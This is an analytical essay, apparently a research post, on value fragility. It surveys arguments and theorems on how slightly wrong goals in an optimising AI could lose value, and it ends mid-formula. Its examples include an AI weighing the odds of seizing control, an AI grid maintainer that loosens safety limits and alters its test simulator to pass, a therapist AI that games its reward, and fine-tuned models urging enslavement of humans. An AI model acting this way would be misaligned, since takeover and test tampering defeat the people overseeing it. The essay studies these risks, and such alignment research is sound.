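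In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the case for fragility also applies between humans. He reconstructs that case from what alignment researchers call extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong utility function ranks familiar options much as the true one does. But an extreme optimiser searches a far larger set of options, where the two rankings may diverge. If the rankings are unrelated there, a top score on the wrong function is no evidence of true value. The chosen outcome should then be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter, or almost nothing.

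Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, since it needs an account of when and why the rankings diverge. But none of its premises are about machines, and it doesn't require values to differ by any minimum amount. If it applies to an AI whose values differ slightly from yours, it seems to apply also to a human whose values do, such as your neighbour.

Carlsmith finds some signs that value might be fragile between humans too. Some of his friends endorse endless repetition of the best experience, or bliss in a simulated world, both of which Yudkowsky used as examples of losing nearly all value. Classical and negative utilitarians think alike in many ways and read the same blogs, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one. Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if you slightly mutate an exact specification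 of worthwhile happiness, the value an AI creates from it "falls off rapidly". If so, two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might find each other's ideal universe worthless.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should distrust even your own future self, because reading a book might change your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and is fairly hopeful about other people's ideal futures. He argues that people who trust humans in general, but expect disaster from an AI whose values are slightly off, need to explain why the two cases differ.

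The obvious answer is that humans share bodies, genes, ways of thinking and much of their upbringing. Carlsmith agrees that they do, but says nobody has shown that these similarities are enough. A defender of fragility who relies on them would have to say how similar two sets of values must be for extreme optimisation to be safe. It would then be an open question whether some AI systems could also be that similar.

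Another answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that still lacks a defence. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* flatly denies that all human values converge on a single point. Yudkowsky argues that an AI's reflection could lead almost anywhere because reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, and Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't be true of people.

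People's values also overlap, but how much this reduces the loss depends on how each person combines the things they value. Suppose Alice cares about happiness and art, Bob cares about happiness and knowledge, and Bob divides all resources equally between the things he values. If Alice adds the value of happiness and art, she gets half of what she could have had. If she multiplies them, she gets nothing, because Bob makes no art.

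Selfish desires may matter less when wealth is vast, because a person can use only so much of it before more impartial concerns take over. Carlsmith notes that if this kind of saturation makes humans safer for one another, designers might try to give an AI values that saturate too. He also thinks people live together tolerably now partly because no one can impose a personal utopia on everyone else, so compromise depends on power as well as values.

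A commenter on the essay objects that if every powerful newcomer with different values made things worse for you, ordinary population growth would be bad for you too, because each birth reduces your share of power. Yet he doubts that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. This is a good objection to the idea that adding actors with different values is always harmful. It is weaker against Carlsmith's case of a single actor who remakes everything, because newborn humans join a society in which they have to work and trade with others.

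### When the AI is the evaluator

If humans would find an AI's ideal future nearly worthless, the AI may think the same of a future that humans run. This doesn't necessarily follow, since one side may be much easier to please than the other. Where it does hold, it affects how much the AI has to gain by seizing control.

Suppose a human-run future would devote 0.1% of all resources to what an AI wants. A successful takeover would give the AI everything, and a failed one nothing. If the AI's values are linear in resources, the human-run future scores 0.001, and a takeover attempt is worthwhile by the AI's standard if its chance of success exceeds 0.1%. If the AI's values follow the saturating function in the table, the human-run future scores about 0.91, and the chance of success would have to exceed about 91%. If humans left the AI nothing, the human-run future would score zero on either function,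 and any chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile.

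## What counts as a small change in motivation

Grace doubted that even the smallest distance between a description and what is truly good would lose everything. In the top-rated comment on Grace's essay, Wentworth replied that "distance" means nothing here until somebody chooses a rule for measuring how far apart two motivations are. He allowed that value might not be very fragile if people measured distance with their own concepts. But nobody knows how to write those concepts down, and he was sure that value is fragile under many of the mathematically simple measures that people can write down. Two goals that seem similar to a person may also be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world.

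Ordinary sentences have the same problem. "The water is now safe to drink" and "The water is not safe to drink" have opposite meanings, but a program that counts the letters that differ would treat them as nearly identical, because only one does.

Wentworth later gave Turner two examples of how a scenario could determine the measure. If one AI takes over suddenly, the measure depends on which things that AI regards as similar. If many AI-run companies compete, outcomes that bring in similar profits may count as similar, even if they differ in other ways.

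### Whether machines learn the right measure

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that machine learning seems very good at learning distance measures. Simple hand-written rules for recognising objects or speech would be very fragile, but trained systems do both well. Similarly, Grace compared leaving consciousness out of a description of value to leaving the nostrils out of a description of a face, an error she thought a trained system was less likely to make.

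Shah himself raised the obvious objection of adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight to mislead a person but enough to make a classifier badly wrong. He thought the training data was too thin for a system to learn the concepts people want, so it learns other features that predict the labels. Wentworth said this was exactly the issue.

Shah predicted that a system would form roughly the human concept of a tree, though perhaps not of a Christmas tree, if it saw more images in more conditions, had touch and sound as well, and could act on the world and watch the results. Wentworth agreed about trees but didn't expect the success to extend to values. If anyone found a method for checking that a machine's concept matches the human one, though, he expected that method to carry over to values.

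Shah was predicting what will happen, while Wentworth wanted to know what anyone could verify beforehand. Wentworth compared himself to an engineer designing the world's largest bridge, who would not rely on the record of smaller bridges without running simulations. He has a strong case when the question is whether to build the bridge. But fragility is about how much value an error would destroy, and a bridge that nobody has checked may still stand. Shah's prediction is therefore the relevant kind of claim about fragility, even if it is hard to be confident in it.

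Shah also conceded that if people froze a system's picture of human values and then greatly increased its abilities, things would be reasonably likely to go badly, though he wasn't sure. His optimism depended partly on the system continuing to learn.

Another commenter proposed testing Grace's analogy by finding the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and seeing whether it looks like a cat. He quoted researchers who had tried something close to this and got images full of noise and meaningless fine patterns. Grace's faces are typical outputs of a trained system, whereas a maximiser looks for the highest-rated output, which can be very different. This result doesn't refute her, because those classifiers learned from the kind of thin data that Shah complained about. But it does mean that a system can be right about nearly all ordinary faces without being close to human judgment on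 the ones a maximiser would choose.

### Five kinds of error

In the earlier example, a maximiser divides its resources between two goods, and the value of the outcome is the product of their amounts. Here the value is scaled so that an even split is worth 1, and the maximiser chooses among 101 splits, which give the first good from 0% to 100% of the resources in steps of 1%. The table shows what happens when the maximiser rates the splits wrongly in different ways.

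| Error in the ratings | Largest error | Average error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating off by up to 0.01 | 0.01 | up to 0.01 | up to 0.02 |
| One worthless split rated 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Second good missing | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Goods weighted 55 to 45 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Sign flipped | 2 | 1.32 | 1 |

The single freak rating is a smaller mistake than the wrong weights by average error, but it loses all the value, while the wrong weights lose 1%. The flipped sign would be among the smallest possible errors if distance were the number of symbols someone has to change in the formula, but it is the largest, or tied for largest, by the other two measures.

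The largest error predicts harm better in this table, since the two errors that are small by that measure are the only two that do little harm. This is partly luck, because a maximiser's loss also depends on which options are available and how much they differ in value.

### Curvature

The wrong weights do little harm because value changes slowly near its peak. Wentworth's toy model of curvature around the best state gives a formula for this. If an error moves the actor's favourite state a distance d from the true best one, the loss is about

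½ × k × d²

where k is the curvature in that direction. In the example above the curvature is 8 and the favourite split moves by 0.05, so the formula gives a loss of 0.01, as in the table.

The curvature makes an enormous difference. A displacement of 0.1 costs 0.5 if the curvature is 100 and 0.00005 if the curvature is 0.01.

But the result reverses if one measures the error differently. Suppose the faulty goal adds a small bonus, s, for every unit of movement in some direction. The actor stops where moving further would reduce true value by more than the bonus adds. This is at a distance of s/k, and the loss is s²/(2k). With a bonus of 0.1, the loss is 0.00005 at a curvature of 100 and 0.5 at a curvature of 0.01. A cook who slightly overrates salt adds only a little too much, because the dish soon tastes bad, but one who slightly overrates long simmering may leave the stew on all day, because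 another hour barely matters.

So the same value function is fragile in opposite directions depending on whether a small error means a small shift in the favourite state or a small slope in the ratings. The choice of units causes a similar problem, because measuring a direction in centimetres rather than metres divides its curvature by 10,000. Comparing the curvature of two directions therefore requires deciding how to compare distances along them.

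The formula also holds only near the best state. An actor with a bonus of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01 moves ten units, which may be too far for the formula to apply. If the best state an actor can reach lies at the edge of what is possible, value may already be falling steeply there, in which case the loss grows in proportion to the displacement rather than its square.

### A guarantee for small errors everywhere

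There is a guarantee that doesn't need a smooth value function. Suppose an actor receives a reward at every step, and its own reward function, the proxy, is never wrong by more than e. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Let the actor follow the policy with the highest average proxy reward, and compare it with the policy that is truly best:

true score of the best policy ≤ its proxy score + e

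≤ proxy score of the chosen policy + e

≤ true score of the chosen policy + 2e

The first and last lines hold because no score can be off by more than e, and the middle line holds because the actor chose the policy with the highest proxy score. So the regret is at most 2e per step, a bound Turner mentions in his review of Grace's essay.

Later rewards often count for less than earlier ones. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor g, the weights 1, g, g² and so on add up to 1/(1 − g), and total regret is at most 2e/(1 − g). With rewards between 0 and 1, an error e of 0.01 and a discount factor g of 0.99, the actor loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

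The proof holds however clever the actor is and whatever world it lives in. A superintelligent maximiser with errors of this kind would still come within 2 points of the best attainable score. Anyone who believes that every slight error is ruinous when the optimiser is powerful enough has to explain why this proof doesn't apply.

Usually the explanation will be that e isn't small. It has to bound the error in every situation the actor could bring about, including those nobody has imagined, and testing a system on familiar cases can't establish such a bound.

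### When a small error exceeds everything at stake

Another weakness of the guarantee is that 2e may be more than the actor could gain or lose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states where this happens. The common state has a reward of 0. An actor that tries to leave it has a small probability p at each step of reaching an instrumental state, a means to an end, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state.

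The best policy is always to keep moving. Its average reward is p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p), which is about 0.97 if M is 100 and p is 1%. The worst policy is to settle in the instrumental state, which gives an average reward of −1.

Now suppose the actor's proxy gives the instrumental state +1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. The error is 2, on a scale of rewards that runs from −1 to 100. Under the proxy, staying in the instrumental state averages 1 per step, while moving on averages 0.99, because each visit to the terminal state requires a long wait in the common one. So the actor stays in the instrumental state, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

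The guarantee still holds, but it only limits regret to at most 4, and the whole gap between the best and worst policies is 1.97. If only the dynamics changed, so that p was one half, the best policy would average nearly 25, and the same error in the proxy would not change the actor's behaviour or cause any loss.

Marklund and colleagues argue that errors of this kind arise naturally when an assistant mistakes a means for an end. In their example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference may treat eating vegetables as something she wants for its own sake, even if she dislikes them and it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

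They model the confusion as a blend of true reward with the future reward that a state leads to. In the world above, a proxy that gives future reward a little over 2% of the weight is enough to produce the worst result. Their main theorem is that any fixed weight on future reward, however small, can do this if M is large enough and p is small enough. A common way of learning rewards from people's choices can do much worse than a slight blend. If people consider future reward when they compare single steps, but the learner assumes they consider only immediate reward, it learns the future reward instead of the true reward.

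The theorem covers only this three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues warn that their definition of the blend is probably too strict to fit real cases. They expect trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding step on the way to them is easy to repeat. They point to an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It had to climb a ladder on its way to a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps coaxing patients through short periods of restraint and never cures them, because a cured patient brings it no more reward.

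### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who study learned rewards have tried to build distance measures that predict regret. Subtracting one reward function from another doesn't work, because multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers a great deal without changing the actor's behaviour. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their sign hardly changes the numbers but reverses every preference, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC*.

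Rewards can also differ harmlessly in a subtler way. If a school pays pupils a pound for entering the library and charges them a pound for leaving, the payments cancel, so pupils have no new reason to go there. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping, and with a suitable adjustment for discounting, it never alters which policy is best.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure called EPIC that ignores both kinds of harmless difference. EPIC first removes potential shaping, then calculates the correlation between the two reward functions over a sample of possible transitions from one state to another. It converts the correlation into a distance, which runs from 0, for rewards under which the same behaviour is always best, to 1, for exact opposites.

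They proved that a maximiser's regret is at most proportional to this distance. The bound also grows with K, which reflects how much more often an optimal actor makes some transition than the sample does. In a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions, even a sample that covers every transition evenly guarantees only that K is at most 10 million. The bound is therefore weakest when an actor often makes transitions that the testers rarely sampled, which is where a fragility theorist would expect trouble.

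An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows that a reward function can measure as close to the true one and still train bad policies. The task is to steer a point around a wall to a goal. They designed a reward function called Mirage that is correct everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on transitions from random movement. Two learned reward functions that trained good policies were further away, at 0.036 and 0.069. But policies trained on Mirage scored about −30, while those trained on the true reward scored −5. When the sample included both random and expert movement, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397, revealing the error.

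EPIC did well on rewards that weren't designed to fool it, as Mirage was. Two other learned reward functions had distances above 0.5 on the random sample, and policies trained on them did badly.

The EPIC distance between two reward functions doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics. In one small grid world, the same route is optimal under both reward functions if the floor is firm, but if it is slippery, a detour away from a cliff is optimal under one of them. The EPIC distance is 0.27 in either case. That is sensible for someone who doesn't know whether the floor will be slippery, but for someone who does, it can be a poor guide to how much value is lost.

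Skalse and colleagues, a group that includes Gleave, object that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the overall size of the rewards, when it should compare it with the gap between the best and worst scores that any policy can get. Their own family of measures, STARC, takes the dynamics into account and comes with a guarantee of the form

loss ≤ U × (best attainable score − worst attainable score) × distance

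where U is a constant for the world in question. They also prove a matching lower bound. If two reward functions are far apart, there is some pair of policies that they rank differently and between which the true difference is large. Any two measures with both properties agree up to constant factors, so they consider the question of how to measure distance between rewards essentially answered.

The guarantee is easy to see in one version of STARC, which scales each reward function so that the gap between its best and worst attainable scores is 1, then subtracts one function from the other. The distance is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that any policy can get on the difference. By much the same argument as for the 2e bound, a maximiser's loss, as a share of the attainable range, can't exceed this distance. In the three-state world, the true reward and the proxy have a correlation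 of more than 0.999 across the states, but this version of STARC, applied to average rewards, puts them about 1.5 apart on a scale where opposites are 2 apart.

The drawback is that someone has to find the best and worst attainable scores, and a distance measure was appealing largely because it avoided that sort of work. Some versions need less computation, and Skalse and colleagues tested many of them on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a typical version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. In a larger simulated task, though, the estimated distance between a reward function and a harmlessly shaped copy of itself was 0.90, but the true distance was 0. The estimates still put the reward functions in the right order.

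A large distance between two sets of preferences doesn't mean that a maximiser will do badly. If a person prefers A to B to C, and the actor prefers A to C to B, the two rankings differ but the actor still chooses A. The disagreement matters only if A becomes unavailable.

These results partly vindicate Wentworth's proposal to build the scenario into the distance measure, which STARC does for a single actor in a known world. But if small distances guarantee small losses, then any change that would destroy most of the value is large by definition, so value can't be fragile to small changes. The disagreement is then about how far from human values an actor's goals are likely to be, which nobody can calculate without a reward function that captures human values, or a good stand-in for one. *Formalizing the fragility of values* puts the question in these terms. It predicts that, of the approximations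 to human values that would actually end up in an AI system, a significant fraction would lead to catastrophe under plausible optimisation, and a significant fraction would lead to something good.

### Narrow training and broad effects

Developers change a language model's behaviour by training it, so they often judge the size of a change by what they altered in the training. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that this is a bad guide. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model further training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time.

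The fine-tuned model also changed in ways unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, such as what to do about boredom or a tiresome husband, while the original model never did. Some answers recommended hiring a hitman or said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

In one control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the broad misalignment depends on the assistant's apparent intent. If they are right, the original training was not a small change in motivation. A person might describe the change as "writes worse code", but the model may have learned something closer to "means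 harm", which is far from helpfulness.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which reports the other experiment on the subject published in *Nature*, more directly supports Wentworth's worry that people and machines measure similarity differently. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or 187, the California penal code section on murder. Training a model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned, even though a human reader would see nothing in them for it to learn.

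Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training shifted a model's internal activity in overlapping directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The activity before fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. These results offer some hope of measuring the distance between two tasks as a model represents it, rather than by how similar the tasks look to people. But predicting test scores is still far from the verification that Wentworth wanted.

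Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, and even to training that adds only a single rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind of adjustment to a model's weights. But it also reports that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but most of that effect came from differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

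Emergent misalignment is sensitive to the length of an answer, which counts against seeing it as a stable change of goals. This sensitivity also gives no reason to think that changes which look trivial to people will have trivial effects.

None of these experiments measures value fragility directly. The researchers changed training data rather than a finished actor's goal, and they counted bad answers rather than lost value. It also isn't clear that the models had acquired a new goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and a model that gives a malicious answer one time in five is very different from a maximiser with a malicious aim.

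## A single powerful actor with slightly wrong goals

Most of the mathematics on value fragility concerns a single actor that optimises without limit and that nobody corrects. If this actor's ratings of outcomes are never off by more than e, the outcome it chooses is at most 2e worse than the best one available, so a disastrous loss requires some large errors. Theorems that predict disaster differ in where these errors occur and in whether the result holds for every faulty goal of a certain kind, for the average one, or only for the worst.

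### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that omits part of what a person cares about. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so a cost function that rises with every attribute determines which states are possible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy score approaches its maximum.

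Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and wellbeing out of the proxy because they are harder to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the platform starts with high diversity and wellbeing but low revenue.

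| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot does good, because the platform had neglected revenue and engagement. After the halfway point it does harm, and the harm gets worse as the proxy approaches its limit. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers the true value by 1.86.

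Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute omitted from its proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose diversity, one of the omitted attributes, were above that value. The robot could then raise its proxy score by reducing diversity slightly and spending the freed resources on revenue, so it would not have settled.

In the platform example, this loses 29% of the best attainable value. The loss can be unlimited in other cases, and their main theorem gives the condition. For every level of value u, the set of states that are worth at least u and that the cost function permits, ignoring the floors, must be compact. This roughly means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without value dropping below u. If the condition holds, then for any u, a low enough floor on any omitted attribute guarantees that the robot eventually pushes true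 value down to u or lower. If it doesn't hold, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

The proof extends the earlier argument. By compactness, one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can raise the proxy further by sacrificing a little more of the omitted attribute, as long as the floor allows it. So no state worth u or more reaches the highest possible proxy score, and once the robot gets close enough to that score, the world must be worth less than u.

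The loss can grow sharply as the floor of y falls. Suppose value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and a state is possible only if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64. If the floor of y is 0, the robot raises x to 4.25, and the value is also 4.25. If the floor is −100, the robot gains only another 0.07 of x but lowers y by another 100, so the value falls to about −96.

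The omitted attribute doesn't have to matter much for the loss to be large. If value were x + 0.01y, leaving out y would look like a trivial mistake, but the loss would still grow without limit as the floor on y fell. The floor would have to be a hundred times lower to do the same damage. This is the theorem's best support for the idea that a small error can be ruinous, and it depends on the neglected attribute being able to get worse without limit.

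The condition can also fail. Suppose a state is possible if x + y is at most 5, value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. The robot lowers x to its minimum, as before, but this is what the person would have wanted.

### Neth's objections

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the model allows only one kind of faulty goal, a "subset proxy", which includes only some of the things people value. A proxy might instead include everything people value but combine it too simply, for example by giving happiness and beauty equal weight because nobody knows the right weights. Or it might track something that people don't value but that tends to go with what they do value. Neth still thinks subset proxies are worth studying, since people often leave out whatever they can't measure. But this limit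 matters for value fragility because the model leaves out slightly wrong weights, the sort of error that Grace thought might be harmless.

The result about floors also applies to proxies that are merely correlated with value. Its proof requires the proxy to increase with the attributes it includes, but doesn't require true value to increase with them. If people care only about x and the robot maximises y, the robot will drive x to its floor, however closely x and y were correlated beforehand.

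Neth also thinks compactness is the wrong condition, too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the theorem describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. In the example with 2^x + 2^y, suppose the floor of y is 0 and the world starts with x and y both at 2. The robot raises the total from 4 to 4.25, so its faulty goal leaves people slightly better off. If the world starts with both at 3, the robot lowers the total from 6 to 4.25.

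The condition is too strong because it excludes every value function with a lower limit, and proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state can be worth less than some amount, then the set of states worth at least that amount contains every possible state, and that set is not compact.

He suggests two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every best attainable state, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
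- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state in which it is at its floor is worse than today.

Given the result about floors, Minimal Balance implies that a robot maximising the proxy will miss the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that it will make the world worse than it was before. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but if its papers become as insignificant as possible, no number of them will make up for the lost significance.

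The Actual Balance condition is plausible in cases like this, but assuming it means assuming most of the conclusion. The robot reduces the attribute to its minimum, and under the condition any such state is worse than the present. We still need to find out whether the condition holds for the things an AI's goal would actually omit.

Neither condition measures how much value the robot loses. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, which Neth considers an advantage because it avoids assuming that value comes in precise amounts. But value fragility concerns the size of the loss. Suppose we keep the example's ranking but score each state at 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), a function Neth uses to show that value can have a lower limit. The best state then scores 0.999 and the robot's final state scores 0.986. The robot still fails by Neth's standard, but it loses only about 1% of the value, which few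 people would call ruinous.

### When neglected things are useful

A LessWrong user, vojtakovarik, objects to both papers' assumption that the cost function rises with every attribute. He thinks this rules out changes that benefit everyone, so a misaligned AI in the model can gain only at people's expense. Suppose two neighbours each spend a month plotting to burn down the other's house, and then do it. If they dropped their plans, they would save themselves the effort and both have better houses. He accepts that such mutual gains will be impossible once someone is using every resource perfectly, but thinks the world is very far from that point.

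This description of the model is slightly too strong. The cost function only limits which states are possible, so a world that starts well inside the limit can improve in every respect. If x and y are both 2, for instance, both can rise. But a robot that optimises indefinitely reaches the limit, and the theorems are about where it ends up.

The assumption is more doubtful when an omitted attribute helps to produce an included one. Suppose a factory has ten units of resources, spends h of them on its workers' health and the rest on machines, and produces h × (10 − h) goods. A manager who cares only about output will still spend five units on health instead of letting it fall to its floor, because with less spending the workers would be sicker and output would fall. If robots later replace the workers, spending on health will no longer add to output, and the manager will stop it.

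A reply to vojtakovarik's post defends the assumption that better outcomes require more resources. It argues that most goals benefit from more computation, which always uses up energy or some other conserved quantity. The reply concedes that the resources required grow so slowly that improvements can easily outweigh them. This seems to support both sides, since it makes conflict over resources inevitable eventually but gives little indication of how soon it would happen.

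### Ruinous goals that pass a test

A designer might notice that the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model are incomplete. Cross and colleagues instead ask whether a ruinous goal could pass a test of its accuracy. In a finite world where no outcome is perfect, misrating one outcome is enough to make a goal ruinous, as in their example of the railway with two switches. That railway has only four settings, but each extra switch doubles the number. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so a goal that misrates just one has an error rate below one in a million. To rule out ruinous goals, the test would have to allow no errors at all.

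Another of their theorems is more encouraging. It applies when ratings can't exceed 1, people rate some outcomes as perfect (a 1), and their ratings take at least three different values. A catastrophic goal must then misrate every perfect outcome and at least one other, so in this model people are safer when they rate more outcomes as perfect. If 100 outcomes out of 1,000 are perfect, the goal must misrate at least 101, and any test that allows errors in at most 10% of outcomes will catch it.

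The reason is that a goal counts as catastrophic only if every possible optimiser produces a bad result. If the actor correctly gives even one perfect outcome the top rating, some optimiser will settle on that outcome. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* describes this strict definition as favouring the researchers, as if people could steer the agent towards a particular optimiser. Without that steering, the protection is weaker. If the actor's only mistake is to rate a terrible outcome as perfect, that outcome ties with the 100 that deserve the rating, and an actor that breaks ties at random has a 1 in 101 chance of choosing it. The protection also depends on the upper limit on ratings. If the actor could give the terrible outcome a rating of 2, one mistake would again be enough to make the goal catastrophic.

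In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out every catastrophic goal. Here a state is a point in a cube with any number of dimensions, and value varies without sudden jumps. The test samples states at random and accepts a goal if the chance of an error bigger than some tolerance is below a set limit. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic goal can always pass, however small the tolerance and the limit are.

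They construct a slightly wrong value function by trimming the highest and lowest values of the true one, so that nothing quite reaches 1 or 0. They then add a narrow spike that reaches 1 at one of the worst states, and a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else so that the scale still runs from 0 to 1. The trimming causes only errors too small to count. The spike and the dip cause large errors, but they can be as narrow as the test requires. A sufficiently powerful optimiser will concentrate on the tip of the spike, where the true value is zero.

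A spike like this is less contrived than it may sound, because in a world with many dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still take up almost none of the space. For example, a region that covers a tenth of the range in each of 100 dimensions fills only 1 part in 10^100 of the total volume, so any feasible amount of random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

The rarity of a terrible outcome gives little protection against a powerful optimiser. Suppose a Boltzmann optimiser rates one terrible outcome at 1 and everything else at 0.9 or less. If the terrible outcome has a starting probability of 1 in 10^50, it becomes at least as likely as everything else combined once the optimising power, k, reaches about 1,150. If the outcome is 10^50 times rarer, with a starting probability of 1 in 10^100, the k needed only doubles, to about 2,300.

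Testers could do better by checking the worst states directly instead of sampling at random. If there is a single worst state and they always check it, no goal that passes can lead to exactly that state. But a goal that passes can still have its spike right beside that state and lead to an outcome almost as bad.

Neither the finite result nor the continuous one shows how often a catastrophic goal would pass. Cross and colleagues call their construction "not particularly natural", and they expect that most of the natural goals that pass a strict test would serve people well. So the theorems are a good reason not to treat a high score on a random test as proof of safety, but they don't give us reason to think that an AI with such a score probably has a ruinous goal.

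### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues also study the kind of proxy that Neth found missing from the earlier model. Here the actor cares about every attribute that people care about and always wants more of each, but it may trade them off differently. They show that, when the set of possible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind drives true value down to η or lower exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or less. The frontier consists of the states where increasing any attribute would reduce another.

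An actor that wants more of everything will always end up on the frontier, so if every state there is worth more than η, the outcome will be too. Conversely, the paper shows that for any state on the frontier, one can construct a goal that rises with every attribute and peaks only at that state.

One example is an AI that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. One state on the frontier has the largest possible number of meals and no customer satisfaction, and there is some goal that values both but would still lead the AI to choose that state.

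Suppose the number of meals and the level of satisfaction can be any two non-negative numbers whose squares add up to at most 1, and that people value the sum of the two. The best state is worth 1.414. An actor that weights the two 55 to 45 chooses a state worth 1.407, a loss of 0.5%. The worst states that an actor with this kind of goal could choose, where one attribute is zero, are worth 1, so the loss can't exceed about 29%. The loss comes close to that limit only when the weights are extremely lopsided, such as 99 to 1, where it is just under 29%.

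Under the theorem, an actor counts as caring about customer satisfaction even if it would give up a million units of satisfaction for one more meal, so the theorem doesn't show that slightly wrong weights are dangerous. The loss also depends on the shape of the frontier. An actor of this kind can reach the worst possible state only if that state is on the frontier, meaning that no other possible state is better in one respect and at least as good in the rest. Cross and colleagues say that this can happen but is "not terribly natural".

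### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to describing what a typical faulty goal would do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, whose three-state world showed how an assistant can mistake a means for an end, treat the designer's true reward function, the proxy and the environment as random, and ask how well a highly capable agent does on average.

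The designer chooses the proxy without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper calls this objective consequentialist because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. Their "contemporary value" is the most a designer can expect from an agent whose policy reflects no knowledge of either the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. "Primordial value" is the most a designer can expect from an agent that understands the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with a random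 objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and people would probably find the result worthless.

The paper treats primordial value as close to zero and contemporary value as much higher. It defines catastrophic performance as anything below a threshold T between the two. This is a demanding standard for the AI's designers, because an outcome can count as catastrophic when they would have done better to leave the AI untrained.

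One example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down parts of itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An untrained AI could not get changes like these accepted.

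Their main theorem gives the least amount of information about the true reward function that the proxy must contain if the agent is to perform at T or better on average:

information ≥ D / p

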